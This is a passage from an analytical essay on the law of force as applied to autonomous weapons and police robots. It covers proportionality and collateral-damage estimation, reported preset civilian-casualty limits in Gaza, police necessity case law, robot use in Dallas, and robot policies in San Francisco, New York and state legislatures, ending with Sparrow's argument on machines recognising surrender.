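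3. *Model the weapon.* Analysts redraw the boundary for a specific weapon, with a radius that includes both its effects and its likely aiming error. If a civilian building is still inside, they look for a gentler method, such as a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, or a different aim point.
4. *Estimate casualties.* If no method clears the area, analysts estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure, using tables of population density and casualty factors. Targets that also serve a civilian purpose always go through this step.
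5. *Decide, or send the decision up.* The commander asks whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the expected advantage, and whether the rules of engagement reserve the decision for a higher level of command.

Steps 2 to 4 are mostly calculation. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that programmers could enable an autonomous weapon to do this kind of analysis, because it relies on objective data and formulas. Step 1 requires recognising the object and making a legal judgement about what it contributes to the enemy's military action. Deciding in step 5 whether the expected civilian harm is excessive is purely a value judgement, which the earlier steps do not settle. Setting an approval limit for estimated casualties also requires a value judgement, although comparing an estimate with that limit is arithmetic.

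The calculation also involves value choices. In the first three levels, the method accepts a risk of serious wounds of just under 10% for an unprotected person standing at the edge of the danger area, and someone had to decide that this was low enough. The instruction also warns that tighter restrictions on a weapon can raise the risk to friendly forces and to the mission, so a commander has to decide how much extra risk to accept for the sake of civilians. French doctrine similarly leaves room for the commander's discretion. CICDE (2014), from the French military's joint doctrine centre, presents its method as a decision-support tool and not as a restrictive framework.

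The calculation also has large gaps. The American method leaves out people who happen to be walking past, cars on the road, weapons that malfunction and secondary explosions. Secondary explosions would matter at a petrol station like the one in Zaporizhzhia. The method also does not apply to tank guns and many other direct-fire weapons.

According to the same instruction, operational experience shows that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. If step 1 is wrong, accurate calculations in the next three steps do not protect the people inside. Defense Daily also suggests that American estimates may be systematically too low. If so, a machine using the same tables would repeat that error in every attack.

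### One estimate, three answers

In an invented case, an enemy radio relay stands beside a house with 200 square metres of floor space, and the danger area of the chosen bomb covers the whole house. If the tables give one person per 10 square metres at night and a casualty factor of 0.25 for this bomb and this kind of building, analysts expect 20 people in the house and 20 × 0.25 = 5 civilian casualties.

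On the first night, the relay carries orders for an assault that is about to overrun a town and would probably collapse without the relay. A reasonable commander could well accept five civilian casualties.

A week later, the enemy has set up five more relays. Destroying this one would now delay messages by only a few minutes, so five casualties look excessive.

After another week, the enemy's units are surrendering and the relay mostly transmits orders to lay down arms. Destroying it would bring no advantage, so even one expected casualty would be too many. The relay may no longer be a lawful target at all.

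The calculation predicts five civilian deaths on each of the three nights, but the military advantage of the strike changes. Schmitt and Thurnher make the same point about an attack on a command-and-control facility that is expected to kill five civilians. The attack yields a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. A program that considers only the house, the bomb and the residents cannot account for this difference.

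Precautions could change the answer even on the first night. If most residents leave during the day, the estimate might fall from five to one. A commander who knows the assault is two days away should wait until morning.

### The argument that machines cannot judge it

Critics of autonomous weapons say that proportionality needs human understanding. Heller collects and answers their arguments in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

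One argument against computing proportionality is that civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The legal scholar Elliot Winter proposes converting both into lives. A program would compare the number of deaths and injuries an attack would cause with the number it would prevent. Heller doubts that this always works and cites an example from Jeroen van den Boogaard, in which an attack would destroy vital civilian infrastructure along with one tank and its four soldiers. To convert that into lives, the program would have to predict who would die without the infrastructure and whom the tank would have killed.

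Winter's unit also depends on whose lives count as saved, which is again the dispute over the safety of the attacker's own troops. Even a perfect common unit would not determine how many civilian deaths per life saved are excessive. The critics are therefore right that no general formula exists. But human commanders judge particular cases without a common unit, and a machine could apply a judgment that a commander had already made.

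Peter Asaro objects that neither lives nor military objectives have a fixed value in proportionality decisions, and that the moral judgement itself partly sets the values. Jarna Petman insists on a fresh assessment in each case and rejects tables that set ratios such as three civilians per destroyed tank.

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that a machine's limits can change as well. Operators could set a limit on civilian harm before launch and revise it by radio while the weapon is searching. A more advanced weapon could adjust the limit itself, for example by raising it for a tank in a large concentration of tanks or lowering it for a tank driving away from the front. But the weapon can only adjust to facts that its own sensors can detect. If officers are negotiating a surrender somewhere else, someone has to send that information to the weapon, and in Ukraine jamming often cuts the link.

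Critics also object that weighing lives against military advantage is a qualitative judgement. Schmitt and Thurnher quote Human Rights Watch's argument that programmers could not make a robot duplicate the psychological processes involved. They answer that the law requires humans to make reasonable decisions, not perfect ones, and that it would be wrong to ask more of machines.

Heller sees no reason to believe that human soldiers make better proportionality assessments than machines, and notes that many military lawyers doubt it too. A cruise missile can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, and civilians may walk into the area in that time. Heller's point is a fair criticism of people who compare machines with an ideal commander, but weak human judgement is not evidence that a machine's would be as good. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves wrote in 2013 that machines were unlikely to make robust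 assessments of military advantage soon, and Heller accepted this ten years later. Language models can now produce a verdict on almost any scenario, so the question is now whether those verdicts are reasonable.

Heller also lists situations in which a machine would have little or nothing to weigh. There are usually no civilians near an incoming missile or a submerged submarine. When the target is an exceptionally important enemy leader, only massive civilian harm would be excessive. But here people have already made the difficult judgment, which is how important the leader is.

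His last argument is that accurate weapons cause less incidental harm and so raise fewer questions of proportionality. That is true when the target is correct, but a tiny drone can also kill the wrong man without hurting anyone else. Accuracy does not prevent misidentification, which is the main source of incidents in the American instruction.

### Limits that commanders set in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher's main proposal is that a commander set the weapon's maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target, after judging that this level generally complies with the law. The machine would then not have to assign a value to anything. They suggest that one civilian casualty per enemy tank would usually be reasonable during intense fighting. If destroying a tank did not justify any civilian casualties at some stage of the war, the commander would not use a weapon with that fixed limit.

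The target's value may fall while the weapon is searching, so the limit must be acceptable at the lowest value the target could have before the mission ends. Shorter missions therefore allow higher limits. For the invented relay, the limit could be five if the weapon searches for an hour on the first night, but it would need to be zero if the weapon stays active for three weeks, because by then destroying the relay brings no advantage. The drawback of a low limit is that it rules out some lawful attacks.

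A limit of zero also means that the machine does not have to assess military advantage. If it attacks only when the forecast civilian harm is zero, the expected harm cannot be excessive, whatever the target is worth. It still has to recognise lawful targets and forecast civilian harm. This is a realistic way to comply with the proportionality rule at sea or in an empty desert. In a city, the limit would rarely allow an attack, and anyone the forecast missed would still be in danger.

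Staying within a limit above zero does not by itself make an attack lawful. An attack expected to kill one civilian may fall within the limit for a tank and still be unlawful if another weapon or a ten-minute delay would have spared that person. The limit also applies to each attack separately, so a group of weapons that destroyed 200 tanks, with a limit of one civilian each, could be expected to kill up to 200 civilians without exceeding it.

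The US military has long experience with a similar number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Defense Daily reports that the military dropped it from its doctrine in 2018, and that some commanders had found it stopped air strikes they wanted to carry out. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that such a number forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before they enter a theatre of war. The Pentagon defended its process for estimating casualties as rigorous and regularly updated. That doesn't address Holewinski's point, because predicting the number of casualties doesn't determine how many are acceptable.

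### The limits reported in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Guardian published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of how the army had chosen targets in Gaza. They said a decision-support system called Lavender scored residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. An internal check of a sample reportedly found that about 90% of Lavender's identifications were correct. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

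According to the same accounts, the army set the acceptable number of civilian deaths in advance. In the first weeks of the war, the limit was 15 or 20 for a low-ranking militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. One officer said the limit for low-ranking militants went up and down and was once as low as five.

The Israel Defense Forces reject this account and say Lavender is only a database. They say that officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and that they do not carry out a strike when the expected harm would be excessive. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order from 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after that day, but maintained that its forces followed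 the law. Preset numbers therefore likely existed, but it is much less certain how officers used them.

With a preset number, officers know who may approve a strike and when they have to stop or ask a superior, and investigators have something specific to examine. But the number does not establish whether 15 civilian deaths are excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher's figure of one civilian for a tank was deliberately cautious, so a higher figure is not automatically unlawful. Still, an army that accepts 15 deaths for one junior fighter has to explain what his death would achieve at that point in the war. The reported changes in the limit raise a similar question, because a cut from 20 to five would be justified only if the value of killing a junior fighter had fallen by three-quarters.

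The number also depends on correct identification. Suppose that 90% of the marked men are militants and that each of ten strikes kills its target and the 15 civilians that the limit allows. Nine militants die, along with 150 bystanders and one civilian whom the system marked by mistake. That is almost 17 civilians for each militant. The mistaken strike kills 16 civilians for no military advantage.

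The count of bystanders was also uncertain. One officer told the Guardian that nobody could know for sure how many people were inside a building. A strike estimated to be within the limit could therefore have exceeded it, or the other way round.

Finally, keeping expected deaths below a limit does not prove that the attacker took precautions. The officers said that the army often bombed junior militants in their family homes because it was easier to find them there. If soldiers could feasibly have attacked such a man on the road or at a military post, with less danger to his family and neighbours, Article 57 required them to do so, even if bombing his home would have met the limit.

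## Necessity in policing and the rules on armed police robots

In war, the duty to choose a less harmful way of attacking protects nearby civilians, while a similar duty in policing also protects the suspect. The main international text is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). They are not a treaty and do not bind governments by themselves, but courts and police forces use them to work out what binding human rights law requires.

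### Two tests for police force

Whether force is necessary depends on the other options available. Officers must try non-violent means first as far as possible, and may use force only if other means have failed or have no prospect of success. Proportionality limits the harm that even necessary force may do, given the seriousness of the offence and the officers' aim.

Force can be necessary but disproportionate, or proportionate but unnecessary. If a shoplifter is getting away and only shooting him in the leg would stop him, the shot is the least harmful option that works, but the harm is far out of proportion to the theft. If a man with a knife is advancing on a shopkeeper, deadly force may be proportionate, but it is unnecessary if an officer can pull the shopkeeper inside and lock the door.

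The rule for firearms is stricter. Officers may fire at a person only when less extreme means are insufficient to counter a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury to themselves or others. They may also fire to arrest someone who presents such a danger or to prevent that person's escape, under the same condition. Intentional killing is lawful only as a last resort to protect life.

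These tests are among the legal limits that a weighted sum cannot capture. Suppose a man with a rifle has barricaded himself in an empty warehouse and cannot hit anyone from there. Every hour of waiting adds overtime pay and keeps a road closed. If a program gave these factors any weight, it would favor killing him once the siege had lasted long enough. The law forbids this because inconvenience does not endanger life. A lawful program would first have to discard every option that the danger does not justify, then choose the least harmful remaining option that would work.

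The meaning of "would work" is less clear. A negotiator might have a 30% chance of talking the man out, and tear gas a 70% chance. The UN text sets no minimum probability, but if force is lawful only when other means have no promise, police should try an option with even a modest chance of success, as long as they can try something else afterwards. An officer facing a raised gun may get only one attempt, so what necessity requires depends heavily on how much time there is.

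### Planning is part of the test

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, lethal force must be "absolutely necessary" for one of a few aims, such as defending someone from violence. The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to the planning of an operation in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), after soldiers killed three Irish Republican Army members in Gibraltar. The judges assessed the actions of the soldiers who fired separately from those of the people who organised the operation.

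Superiors had told the soldiers that a car bomb was in place, that any of the three suspects could set it off by pressing a button, and that the suspects would probably do so if challenged. When the soldiers moved in, the suspects moved their hands as though reaching for a detonator. All four soldiers shot to kill, and one suspect had sixteen bullet wounds. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to fire, and it found that their actions did not in themselves violate the right to life.

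By ten votes to nine, the court found that the operation as a whole violated the right to life. The authorities had photographs of the suspects and an arrest team near the border, but let the suspects in. A soldier who had looked at the car only from outside reported a "suspect car bomb", which meant little more than that he could not rule one out. The men sent to make the arrests took this to mean there was definitely a bomb. They had been given guesses "as certainties", in the court's words, and were trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead.

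The nine dissenting judges thought the majority was judging with hindsight. The planners had incomplete information, the suspects were trying to conceal their intentions, and a large bomb in the town centre could have killed many people. Even the majority agreed that each assumption had been possible at the time. But several plausible assumptions can be unlikely to all be true. If five independent assumptions each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about one in three. The planners told the soldiers that all the assumptions were fact, so the soldiers had no reason to allow for error.

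Software can repeat this mistake. If a classifier passes on the label "armed attacker" without its probability, the operator or the next program receives a guess presented as a certainty. The people who choose the training data, the threshold and the response are in much the same position as the Gibraltar planners. No court has decided such a case, but under the reasoning in *McCann*, the state would have to show more than that the machine responded correctly to its inputs.

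### The American test

The main limit on police force in the United States is the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable seizures. In 1974, a Memphis officer shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old burglary suspect, as he climbed a fence to escape. The officer believed Garner was unarmed. The Supreme Court ruled in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that police may not use deadly force just to stop a suspect from escaping. They need good reason to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious physical harm to someone.

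*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test for police use of force. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in, and Graham's foot was broken during the stop. The Supreme Court held that judges must ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, without hindsight, and allow for how often officers have to decide in a split second. Relevant factors include how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he resisted or fled.

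"Reasonable" is a looser standard than "necessary". As Duck of Minerva notes, American law does not limit officers to the minimum force needed. A shooting can therefore be constitutional and still violate the UN principles. States may set stricter rules, and since 2020 California has allowed deadly force only when it is necessary in defence of human life.

Until recently, some American courts judged a police shooting only by the moment before it. In 2016, Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes because the car had unpaid tolls. Felix told Barnes to get out, but Barnes restarted the engine. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired two shots into the car without being able to see inside. Barnes died. The lower courts considered only the two seconds between the jump and the first shot. They ruled for Felix because a man clinging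 to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the "moment-of-threat" rule. Judges must consider all the relevant circumstances, including what happened earlier, and the inquiry "has no time limit". Earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look more or less dangerous. In a 2014 case, for example, a driver had nearly come to a halt when an officer shot him, but the five minutes of reckless driving beforehand helped justify the shooting.

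The moment-of-threat rule resembles a threat-based decision rule because both depend on an estimate of danger at a single instant. The Supreme Court repeated an earlier statement that there is no "on/off switch" for deciding whether force is reasonable, and a fixed threshold is such a switch. The decision binds judges who review force rather than engineers who write software, so it does not outlaw a programmed threshold. But if a robot's program used only the current camera frame, it would leave out facts that a court would later consider, such as why the police were there and whether the person had cooperated so far.

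Looking at more facts does not always favour the suspect. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Backs Officer in Deadly Force Case Using New Test* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the federal appeals court considered the whole encounter and again ruled for Felix. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Fomby and Fomby (2026) asked the Supreme Court on behalf of Barnes's mother to take the case a second time. They argue that the appeals court has in effect allowed police to shoot any driver who might flee. They represent one side, but they also point out that the judge who wrote the 2025 ruling had said in 2024 that the shooting was unreasonable if one considered all the circumstances. If the same judge can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, there is little in the test that a programmer could turn into code.

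The 2025 Supreme Court decision also left open whether it counts against an officer if he created the danger himself, for instance by jumping onto a moving car. Police robots make this question more important because they often give officers a way to avoid the danger.

### A decision model for officers

Court tests apply afterwards, when lawyers have had months to examine the evidence. Officers also need a procedure to use at the time. Police in England and Wales use the National Decision Model, which the College of Policing, their professional body, maintains. It has five steps, with the police code of ethics at the centre:

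1. Gather information and intelligence.
2. Assess the threat and risk, and develop a working strategy.
3. Consider powers and policy.
4. Identify options and contingencies.
5. Take action and review what happened.

After the fifth step, the officer starts again with whatever has changed. If a suspect drops his knife while the officer is raising a weapon, for example, the earlier assessment no longer holds. A threat-based rule covers the first two steps and then skips to the fifth. It leaves out the check on legal powers and the search for other options, the two steps where an officer would notice that force is unnecessary.

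The model does not specify how much information is enough or how to choose between a risky rescue and a slow negotiation, so a programmer would have to decide both. The College also accepts that officers in a fast-moving incident may be unable to work through the steps separately. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies and no compulsory national model.

### What changes when a robot goes in

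When police send a robot in and stay out of range, one common justification for force no longer applies. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* notes that officers may use force to protect their own safety, but a robot does not have to fear for its life. A man who attacks the robot with a baseball bat is damaging property, which may be grounds to arrest him but not to shoot him.

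Defence of other people, such as a hostage, a passer-by or an officer within range of the suspect's gun, remains as strong a justification for force as before. To justify force by a robot, police therefore have to identify who would be hurt if the robot did nothing. If nobody else is in danger, deadly force is unlawful even when the robot predicts with certainty that the suspect will attack it.

Robots cannot complete most arrests, however, because an officer eventually has to go in and handcuff the suspect. Police may argue that force by the robot now protects that officer later. This argument works only if someone has to go in soon. If police can wait, they would be creating the danger by entering, which is the issue the US Supreme Court left open. European courts already have a basis to consider it, because *McCann* requires planners to minimise the use of lethal force as far as possible.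 A police force that owned a suitable robot but sent officers to the door and then shot the suspect might have to explain why it had not used the robot.

Both supporters and opponents of armed police robots can draw on the United Nations principles. Under one principle, governments should give officers shields, helmets and bulletproof vehicles "to decrease the need to use weapons of any kind", and an unarmed robot serves the same purpose. But under the same principle, governments should also develop non-lethal weapons as alternatives to guns, and a robot could carry those too.

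A robot also usually gives police more time. American judges make allowances for split-second decisions because officers on the scene often have no choice but to decide quickly. An operator watching a barricaded man on a tablet from a safe place can take longer, so there is much less reason to make the same allowance. Officers must identify themselves and warn that they are about to fire, with enough time for the person to respond, unless a warning would put officers or others at risk or would be pointless. With no officer in the room, fewer cases fall under this exception. But if a man is about to stab a hostage, the robot gives police no extra time, and any delay in the video link leaves the operator with less.

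Officers have poorer contact with a suspect when they work through a robot from a distance. The New York City Police Department's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) lists limitations that its remotely controlled ground vehicles often face, including restricted camera angles, poor lighting and trouble transmitting video. The department's newer robots address some of these problems and carry two-way audio, so an officer can talk to the suspect, but the suspect may not know who is speaking or what the robot can do. The operator may not see a child behind a sofa, or that the object in the suspect's hand is a phone. Using a robot thus makes it harder to judge what someone intends, even though the law then requires a better justification for force.

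The UN principles also require medical aid for the injured at the earliest possible moment. None of the robots in the NYPD policy can dress a wound, and officers who stay back because the scene is too dangerous cannot treat a person their robot has just hurt.

People disagree about whether distance makes operators more careful or more willing to kill. Duck of Minerva argues that it could make them more willing, based on experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene. He asked people whether they would kill one person to stop a runaway trolley from killing five. 31% said yes if they had to push the person off a bridge by hand, 59% if they could use a switch, and 63% if they could use a switch at a distance.

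These numbers are weaker evidence about robots than they seem, because nearly all of the increase came from replacing the push with a switch, and distance added only four percentage points. An officer with a pistol already kills by pulling a trigger, so a robot adds distance but does not replace a physical act with a mechanical one. The participants were also imagining a case in which an innocent bystander died and they themselves were under no threat. A reply below the article argues the opposite, that an operator who is not on the scene no longer has to shoot before someone shoots him. Both this argument and the worry that a person on a screen seems less real are plausible, but neither the experiments nor the reply measured what police operators do.

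### Dallas, 7 July 2016

Micah Johnson opened fire on police in Dallas as a protest against police brutality was ending, killing five officers and injuring nine other people. After a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiation, police sent a bomb disposal robot into the college building where he was hiding and detonated explosives beside him. Har and Lauer (2022) report in *Police can now legally use killer robots and they’ve already deployed them* that no American police department had killed a suspect with a robot before. A grand jury declined to charge the officers, and many people praised the police chief's handling of the standoff.

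The case for killing Johnson is strong on proportionality, because he had already murdered several people, was still armed, and had told negotiators that he had planted bombs. Even Duck of Minerva, which raises concerns about what the method might lead to, does not dispute that deadly force was justified.

Necessity is harder to judge, because the public facts do not show whether a less harmful option would have worked. Officers who tried to rush Johnson might well have died, but with the robot, nobody had to rush him. The remaining danger came from his rifle and from the bombs he claimed to have planted. If he could hit nobody from his position, police could have waited longer. The reply to Duck of Minerva also points out that a robot able to deliver explosives can usually deliver tear gas or a stun grenade. But gas might have failed, and police could not safely assume that the bombs were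 a bluff.

The grand jury had to decide only whether to bring criminal charges, so it did not settle the question either. In the Gibraltar case, a local jury found the killings lawful because they were reasonably justified, but the European Court applied the stricter standard of absolute necessity and found a violation.

Explosives are also a crude form of force. Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, told Har and Lauer that there are often better options, because bombs can hurt bystanders and damage buildings. Police in Maine have used robots at least twice to place charges meant only to open a building. In 2018, a small charge meant to knock down an outside wall brought down the roof of the house. The man inside survived, although he was shot twice afterwards. In 2020, a charge blew off a door as planned, but the suspect came out firing and police shot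 him dead. Both cases still ended in a gunfight with officers, so the robot did not remove the danger to them.

### San Francisco's week of permission

Since 2022, California has required police to get approval from local elected officials for military-style equipment, so San Francisco had to write down what its robots could do. One member of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, proposed banning all use of force by robots against people. The police wanted to keep the option of using explosives. On 29 November 2022, the board sided with the police, eight votes to three.

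The approved policy let police kill with a robot only if an officer's or bystander's life was in imminent danger and other means could not subdue the threat. Only the holders of three senior posts could authorise this. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) describes such use as a last resort and adds that the department had no armed robots and no plans to fit robots with guns.

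The conditions resembled the UN test, but they did not require commanders to try the alternatives first. Commanders could instead conclude that the alternatives would not work. This is sensible when a gunman is shooting into a crowd, but in a siege it would have allowed a commander to skip negotiation by predicting that it would fail. Commanders could also count the risk to officers without considering whether the robot already allowed officers to stay away.

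The police also classified the explosives oddly. They called a charge that could "incapacitate or disorient" a suspect an intermediate use of force, but put it in a higher category if it caused serious injury or death. A commander has to choose the category before the explosion, so he cannot use a rule based on the result to determine how much justification he needs.

*San Francisco Board of Supervisors Halts Lethal Robot Policy* (Grimes, 2022) reports that the board reversed its decision on 6 December after a public backlash and sent the matter back to committee. *Governing* later described the result as a ban on lethal force by robots. Oakland's police also gave up a plan to put shotguns on robots, but said they would equip the robots with pepper spray. John Lindsay-Poland, who monitored police equipment policies in California for a Quaker organisation, told Har and Lauer that many of the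 policies were vague about armed robots and that some departments might assume they had permission.

### New York's policy of February 2026

The NYPD policy, dated 4 February 2026, covers three types of ground robot, including the four-legged Digidog. The robots are "not designed for or equipped with any weaponry ...". Police may not use them for "immobilizing a vehicle or suspect", or for crowd control, routine patrol or surveillance. A separate safety section warns against using the robots as weapons or to cause harm on purpose. A trained operator must stay at the scene and control the robot throughout.

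This policy goes much further than San Francisco's ban on lethal force. Tear gas, stun devices and pinning a person down would be hard to reconcile with its text. But it is a department's own policy, not a law passed to restrict police weapons. The city's surveillance law requires an addendum describing any new uses the department adds, but the department writes the addendum itself.

The department also does not record or store video or sound from the robots. This protects the privacy of people in view, but if an operator injured someone, investigators would have no recording from the robot. In the Barnes case, dashboard camera footage showed what happened in the few seconds around the shooting. American courts must now consider the whole encounter, so a missing recording matters more than it used to.

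### A proposed moratorium

The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, proposes a moratorium on all robotic force against people, including less-lethal force. It would bar police from arming a robot for use against a person, using one in a way "reasonably likely to cause death or injury", or using one "to physically threaten a person". A separate rule would bar robots from deliberately touching people without consent or blocking their path, except to protect that person during a rescue or to keep people away from a hazard.

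Two cases illustrate how the proposal would apply. In Lubbock, Texas, in 2024, police used a robot to spray tear gas into a room. When the suspect ran out, they drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down, according to Governing. The moratorium would forbid the gas, and the rule on contact would forbid the pinning. In Los Angeles County in 2016, a robot with a claw took a gun away from an armed suspect. If the claw touched only the gun, the proposal would seem to allow this, but it doesn't address the risk that the man might grab the gun first.

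The group gives two reasons for a temporary ban on all use of force by police robots. It considers oversight of American police too weak, partly because legal protections often shield officers from liability, and it wants research on how such robots affect people. It also reports the counterargument that a ban might lead to deaths, because a robot could let police use an irritant from a safe distance where they would otherwise have used guns. Opponents of armed robots answer that police would use force more often if it were easier, that weapons misfire, and that someone could hack the robot.

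The case for a moratorium is stronger for lethal force. Police have rarely wanted to kill with a robot, so a ban would prevent little that they want to do, and a mistaken killing cannot be undone. For less-lethal force, the outcome depends on what the robot replaces. Using gas is better than shooting someone but worse than talking for two more hours. A rule could separate these cases by allowing robots to use less-lethal force only where an officer could lawfully have used a gun, but the Policing Project's draft has no such exception.

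### State laws, bills and a veto

American legislatures have proposed more bans than they have passed. North Dakota has prohibited lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, but not less-lethal ones. In Massachusetts, a 2023–24 bill against weaponised robots failed despite joint support from the American Civil Liberties Union and Boston Dynamics, which makes the Digidog. California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on the grounds that police must "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force", according to Governing. The same article describes a New York state bill that would also ban unarmed police robots that "may potentially cause injury", which, read literally, could cover almost any 70-pound robot used on stairs.

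Massachusetts tried again with bill H.5444, which was advancing shortly before the formal session was due to end on 31 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*, the bill would ban making, selling or using robots with weapons, and using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. Victims could sue. Police could still use robots in defined circumstances, such as bomb disposal and emergencies with an imminent threat, but would have to report on their use.

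The emergency exception is the most important part of the bill for armed robots, because almost every serious proposal to arm one, from Dallas onwards, concerns an emergency with an imminent threat. If the exception extends to weapons, the bill would allow the use that prompted the debate and ban mostly uses nobody has asked for. If the exception covers only unarmed robots, the bill is close to a full ban. The debate was still going on 30 November 2026, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published Guariglia (2026), *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*.

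### Federal rules and rules abroad

Congress has not passed a general law on armed police robots. A 2018 aviation law bars flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it, but the law does not apply to robots on the ground.

Federal policy on force comes closer to necessity than the Constitution requires. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has allowed its officers to use deadly force only when they reasonably believe that someone faces an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not use it merely to stop a person from escaping. President Biden ordered other federal law enforcement agencies to match or exceed this standard. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but this did not by itself change the Justice Department's policy. The policy has no separate rule for robots and does not bind state or city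 police, who do most of the policing in the United States.

Outside the United States, the German state of Bavaria has one of the clearest rules. Its police law permits drones for certain kinds of surveillance but prohibits arming them with either lethal or less-lethal weapons. Like North Dakota's law, it covers only machines that fly. In England and Wales, the general law allows police to use only force that is reasonable in the circumstances, whether by hand or through a robot. Any killing must also meet the standard of absolute necessity from the Gibraltar case.

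## Restraint: surrender, capture and the choice not to fire

Police may use force only when nothing less harmful would work. Soldiers who attack enemy fighters face no such general rule, so restraint in war depends more on specific prohibitions and on choice. The law forbids soldiers to shoot an enemy who has thrown away his rifle and raised his hands. It permits them to shoot an enemy asleep in his trench but does not require it, and their commander may prefer to capture and question him. Soldiers also sometimes show mercy, and no legal text lists the occasions for it. They spare a man they may lawfully kill, and would gain by killing, simply because they do not want to kill him.

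### Who is out of the fight

A fighter is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") and protected from attack if he is in the enemy's power, is defenceless because of unconsciousness, shipwreck, wounds or sickness, or clearly expresses an intention to surrender. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) takes these conditions from the ICRC's study of customary law. The law also forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) calls this denial of quarter.

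Additional Protocol I protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or "in the circumstances, should" recognise, as hors de combat, so failing to look is no excuse. The 1977 treaty does not specify whether a machine's weak sensors count among the circumstances, which would allow an army to reduce its legal duties by buying worse sensors.

An attacker has to distinguish a man lying still because he is wounded from one lying in ambush. On land, soldiers usually surrender by laying down their weapons and raising both hands, but the ICRC's commentary accepts that a soldier taken by surprise may raise his arms while still carrying a weapon. A white flag traditionally signals a request for talks. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, a British lieutenant and two soldiers walked towards a white flag and were killed, possibly by Argentinians who did not know about the flag.

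A person who surrenders must make it clear. In *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered the death of Tamás Kaszás, who led a group of insurgents in the Hungarian town of Tata in 1956. Kaszás had a hidden handgun, and one of his own men asked him to give it up. After an argument he drew it from his coat, and an army captain ordered his soldiers to fire. Kaszás may have been about to hand the gun over or to use it. The court was not convinced that he had laid down his arms, because he had never clearly signalled surrender.

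### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that autonomous weapons may be unable to recognise surrender. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to attack people who have clearly signalled that they surrender.
2. A weapon that selects its own targets must therefore detect the signal, unless a person can do so for it.
3. This is harder than detecting a soldier or a tank, because the weapon has to work out what people are doing, often through smoke or in poor light.
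4. The signals differ between countries and types of unit, so the weapon has to infer an intention from the context.
5. Some surrenders are tricks, so it also has to tell real intentions from feigned ones.
6. Machines will not manage this reliably for years, at least in many kinds of combat.

He concludes that such weapons are ethically doubtful in many useful roles, though not in all of them.

The third premise is the most outdated. In 2015, Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving platform across a range of environments. Drones in Ukraine now track vehicles in combat, and ordinary software can follow the position of a person's limbs. Surrender is probably easy to detect now when a man stands in daylight with his hands up, but not when he is crawling out of a smoking bunker.

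The fifth premise proves less than it seems to, because a machine could obey the prohibition without judging anyone's sincerity. It would take every clear signal of surrender at face value and fire only after a hostile act. It would forgo some lawful attacks, since soldiers may fire on a surrender that they reasonably judge to be a trick. That would be a military disadvantage, but it would not make the machine unlawful.

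The fourth premise is the most convincing. A programmer can list the standard signals, but frightened people improvise. No list would have shown what Kaszás meant to do with his gun.

There is a separate dispute over how reliable a machine has to be. Sparrow considers three standards: the actual record of human soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends the first. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argues that robots could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, but he lists recognising who is hors de combat among the "profound technological challenges" that remain. Even machines that recognised 95% of surrenders would be expected to attack about 12 of every 250 people who surrendered to them. Nobody can say whether soldiers do better, because there is no reliable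 count of surrendering people shot in battle.

How long the weapon operates by itself also matters. A heavy torpedo can travel for about 40 minutes, and its target may surrender during that time. If the torpedo then hits the ship, Sparrow would call this a tragedy but not a crime, because the person who fired could check beforehand that the ship had not surrendered. If a submarine drone hunts across a wide area for months, nobody checks any particular target. Sparrow is undecided about such missions, even where the chance of hitting someone who has surrendered is low.

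### Signals, delays and limits on targets

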